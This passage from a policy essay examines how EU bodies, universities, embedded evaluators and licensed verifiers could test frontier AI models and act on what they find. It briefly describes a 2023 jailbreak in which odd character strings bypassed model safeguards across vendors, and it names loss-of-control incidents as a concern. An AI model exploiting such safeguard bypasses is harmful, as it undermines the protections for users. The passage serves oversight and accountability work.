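The panel can't demand anything from a provider directly. A rapporteur, the member who leads one of the panel's tasks, can ask the AI Office to obtain documents if at least a third of the members agree (20 when all 60 places are filled). The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary.

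The Office has two weeks to decide, but if it asks for more details, the two weeks start only once it has them. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may read them, so most of the members who backed the request cannot.

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk, for example because its provider used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. An alert can therefore start an investigation or bring a model under stricter rules. Issuing one requires a majority of all the panel's members, or 31 of 60.

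Once it receives a complete alert, the Office again has two weeks to request information, begin an evaluation, demand changes or close the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. This gap is strange because an alert needs more votes than a request and concerns a possible danger to the public.

Another weakness is that the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members can prepare alerts on their own initiative, but a member who noticed a danger the Office had overlooked would apparently have to investigate it unpaid.

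### No alert so far

The panel doesn't appear to have issued any alerts by late November 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's qualified alerts to monitor models during the year before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen to discuss incidents in which providers had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI systems that help build their successors. Members then contributed questions to the information requests the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

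The panel first met in person on 23 November. Members were still working out the scope of their first tasks, on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Commission mentioned no alert in its account of the meeting. The panel could have issued one in private, because alerts are not on the regulation's list of documents that must be public, but this seems unlikely so early.

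The Commission can request information without an alert, so the lack of alerts hasn't stopped it from acting. An alert would matter more if the Office had missed a danger, or if political pressure made it reluctant to investigate. The Office could still close the alert, but only by rejecting the formal view of at least 31 experts.

### Sixty experts are not sixty testers

If each member gave the panel 20 days a year, the panel would have 1,200 person-days, enough for 1.25 thorough tests at the 960 person-days per test assumed earlier. The usual team for a task, a rapporteur and two contributors, would have 60 person-days, or one-sixteenth of what a thorough test requires.

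But 60 days is plenty of time to read a provider's safety report, notice that a test used too little computing power, and decide which records to request. An Office with about 40 safety staff can't have a specialist in every risk, and experts in biology or hacking could save it weeks of work on the wrong question. The panel therefore mainly contributes judgement, as it did with its questions in October.

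Panel members can also evaluate a model for the Commission, using the Commission's legal right of access. The Commission must first check whether the evaluation would compromise a member's other work for the panel, and reassign that work if so. A member with a full-time university job can't spend months testing a model unless the university releases them. To get much more testing from academics, the Commission would have to pay for whole teams outside the panel.

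### One place to report a flaw

Most researchers who find a flaw in a model don't sit on any panel. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, suggests a system for handling reports from these researchers. Several of the group had also proposed the safe harbour for researchers. Under the new system, researchers would use a standard form to state which version of a model failed, how to reproduce the failure and whom it could harm. Providers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected.

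The centre would be useful because one flaw can affect several companies. In 2023, a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that bypassed the models' safeguards. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Without a centre, researchers have to find the right person at each provider, and a small company that has built a product on one of the models may never hear about the problem.

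Software security already has such a centre, the CERT Coordination Center, which Carnegie Mellon has run since 1988 with US government funding. It receives reports of software flaws, contacts the companies affected and normally publishes the details after 45 days, even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The deadline gives companies a reason to act even though the centre has no power over them.

AI flaws are harder to handle than software bugs. A software bug can usually be reproduced consistently, while a model may give a harmful answer in only 3% of attempts. A provider can also block the exact wording in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. The centre's staff would therefore need to run each serious test many times and try variations.

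Suppose a centre received 1,000 reports a month, spent 20 minutes reading each one, and spent two days reproducing each of the 50 most serious. It would need about two full-time staff for the reading and five for the reproduction, far fewer than the 120 people the AI Office's safety unit would need to hire to reach the proposed 160. But the centre couldn't make an unwilling provider fix anything, so it would also have to send serious reports to a regulator.

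### Paying for university tests

A regulator can pay universities through grants or contracts. A grant lets researchers choose their own question, which suits the search for unknown hazards. A contract lets the regulator specify the claim to test, the model version and the deadline, and pay the same fee whatever the result, so contracts are better for confirming findings.

Governments already use both grants and contracts to fund outside work on AI safety. In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on how AI could harm society as a whole. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

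Contracts with universities could also give a government more testers than it would get by spending the same money on its own staff. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, ten more people at CAISI would cost $3.5 million. If a university researcher costs $150,000 a year including overheads, the same money would pay for 23 of them. However, a regulator's own staff are available at short notice and can more easily handle secret information. A university team might need weeks to agree a contract, so a regulator would do better to sign standing agreements with several universities before it needs their help.

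The contract should also let the researchers publish without the regulator's permission. Otherwise a government could suppress a university's results as easily as it paused CAISI's reports.

Shared software means this work takes less effort. Inspect, which AISI released in 2024, is a free, open-source tool for building and running evaluations. It separates the test questions, the method for drawing out the model's answers, and the scoring. A second team can therefore keep the questions and scoring, give the model better tools or a larger token limit, and measure how much that change alone affects the result.

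Sharing tests also helps with confidentiality, because a university can send its test to a regulator to run on a model that the university isn't allowed to see. But a shared tool can spread a scoring mistake to every team that uses it. Publishing the questions also lets providers train on them, deliberately or by accident, so a regulator needs to keep some unpublished.

### Evaluators inside the company

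Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours putting outsiders inside AI companies. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this passage approvingly in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists one of them as "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access". Testing and auditing are a separate principle, so Amodei evidently wants embedded evaluators to add to other outside checks rather than replace them.

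Someone with an employee's access could examine unreleased models and ask staff how they made decisions. That person might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters sooner.

METR has already done something similar at Anthropic, but only by invitation and with heavy redactions. A law could partly fix this by giving evaluators the right to enter and to send the full report to a regulator and a redacted version to the public. Without those rights, a company might withdraw "employee-like access" if it disliked the findings.

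Evaluators who spend a year among a company's staff may also start to see problems the way the company does. US bank regulators face the same risk when they station examiners inside large banks, and they limit it by moving examiners to another bank after a few years. AI evaluators could rotate too, but with so few leading providers, they would have to keep each company's secrets from its competitors.

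An embedded evaluator might also give the AI Office excellent evidence about an unreleased model, but the Office might have little authority over that model because it is unclear whether the AI Act covers testing.

### Private verifiers with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that did its job badly.

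Companies would pay for the specialists whom governments struggle to hire, and verifiers could compete to invent better tests. But verifiers could also compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. That danger would grow if a certificate protected companies in court. A California bill of 2025, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, but it didn't become law that year.

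Anthropic has proposed requiring large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. But hiring an evaluator creates a financial tie unless the payment goes through a pool that the developer doesn't control.

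A government that licenses verifiers has to decide who qualifies. The AI Office has held a workshop on this and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Even a strict entry test wouldn't show whether a verifier did honest work afterwards. Academics could help by repeating a random fifth of the verifiers' tests, as the colleges in Gujarat did. This would need far fewer academics than testing every model from scratch, and verifiers would know that someone might expose a careless or dishonest result.

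### A few with deep access, or many with little

Embedded evaluators and outsiders with ordinary accounts are good at finding different problems. In an invented example, a provider has two hidden problems. Its staff have switched off a filter for some users, and a certain way of wording requests defeats the model's safeguards. Each of three embedded teams has a 50% chance of finding the disabled filter and a 30% chance of finding the wording. A hundred university teams with ordinary accounts can't find the disabled filter, but each has a 2% chance of finding the wording.

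| | Chance that someone finds the disabled filter | Chance that someone finds the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Three embedded teams | 88% | 66% |
| 100 university teams | 0% | 87% |
| Both groups | 88% | 95% |

Each university team is much weaker than an embedded team, but the 100 university teams together are more likely to find the wording than the three embedded teams, provided their methods vary enough. If the university teams copied each other's methods so closely that they were worth only 20 independent attempts, their chance would fall from 87% to 33%. The embedded teams could also all miss the same thing, especially if the provider briefed them in the same way.

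The case for deep access is strongest for examining unreleased models and detecting faulty internal procedures or deliberate concealment. A large group of outsiders is better at finding problems that depend on how people use a model, because no small team can anticipate everything that millions of users will try. A large group is also harder to silence, since a provider would have to close many accounts.

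University researchers and embedded evaluators could help each other. A university team might notice that a model suddenly refuses fewer requests but not know why, and an embedded evaluator could look up what had changed that week. This would only work if a regulator or reporting centre passed the question on and the evaluator were free to pursue it.

### From a university's finding to an order

This example is invented, but the legal rules are real. A provider reports that its model gave harmful help with cyberattacks in response to 2% of 1,000 dangerous requests. A university team writes 400 requests of its own that fit the provider's description of its test. An automated grader marks 44 of the answers as harmful. Two people read those answers and judge eight of them harmless, which leaves 36 failures, or 9% of the 400 requests.

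Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, because the 95% margin of error runs from about 6% to 12%. The gap also matters in practice because an attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 18% at the provider's rate and 61% at the university's.

The case could stall before the team has finished. The provider might close the team's account for sending dangerous requests, or replace the model halfway through. A cautious university might tell the team to stop.

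If the team finishes, a second university repeats the test under a standing contract with the regulator. Without a contract, the first team might struggle to find anyone willing to repeat it. The second team uses the same version of the model and the same settings in Inspect, but writes 400 new requests. It finds 28 failures, or 7%, so the combined rate is 8%. If it had found a failure rate of only 2%, someone would have to work out whether the first team's requests were unusually hard before taking the case further.

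The researchers then send their report to the provider and the AI Office on the same day. If the provider has signed the EU's Code of Practice and accepted the team as an evaluator, it can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. The provider replies that the universities' requests were harder than its own, and strengthens a filter. This makes users safer, but could also end the case because the urgent problem seems to have gone. Nobody would then learn why the published figure was so low, or whether the provider's other figures are just as unreliable.

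Suppose the Office takes no action, so a member of the Scientific Panel drafts an alert. At least 31 members have to agree that there is a concrete risk at EU level, which is much harder to show than that a statistic is inaccurate. If the harmful answers contain only what any hacking textbook explains, members may reasonably vote against the alert. The researchers therefore need to show what an attacker could do with the answers. Members would probably reject many alerts of this kind, in some cases rightly.

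If the alert passes, the AI Office can close it, ask for more details or pursue it. In this example, the Office pursues it, and the Commission demands the provider's 1,000 requests, its scoring instructions and the results of every run. The provider may object that some of this is a trade secret, or answer slowly and incompletely.

The records might show that the provider ran one test honestly but with requests that were too easy. The Commission would then have little to punish, but good reason to want a better test. The records might instead show that the provider ran the test three times with different settings, got failure rates of 2%, 6% and 9%, and published only the lowest. If the provider had also given the Commission the 2% figure as though it were the only result, the Commission could fine it for supplying misleading information.

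The Commission next has its own experts evaluate the model, because it can formally demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation supports serious concern. It then tells the provider to strengthen its safeguards, or accepts a binding promise to do so. Because no law sets an acceptable failure rate, the two sides could argue for months about whether the target should be 1% or 3%, and the provider could go to court.

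Someone also has to test whether the provider's fix works, as California's engineers did with Volkswagen's recalled cars. The testers need new requests, because the provider may have fixed only the model's responses to the old ones. If they try 400 new requests and find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.75%.

| Step | Assumed time | Who could stop the case |
|---|---|---|
| Second university repeats the test | 4 weeks | The provider, or a funder that won't pay |
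| Panel drafts an alert and votes | 3 weeks | 30 members who don't support it |
| AI Office considers the alert | 2 weeks | The AI Office |
| Commission requests records and gets a reply | 4 weeks | The provider, by delaying |
| Commission's experts evaluate the model | 8 weeks | The Commission, if it lacks experts |
| Commission agrees or orders changes | 4 weeks | The Commission or a court |

The whole process takes 25 weeks. If the case had an 80% chance of getting through each of the six steps, it would have a 26% chance of reaching the end. The AI Office doesn't need an alert to request information, so it could act directly on the universities' report. That would remove two steps and five weeks, and raise the chance of reaching the end to 41%.

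The provider might still replace its model within those 20 weeks, but the universities would have their method and software, and could test the new model within days if they had kept some requests secret. If the order also covered the provider's later models, the Commission would not have to start again each time.
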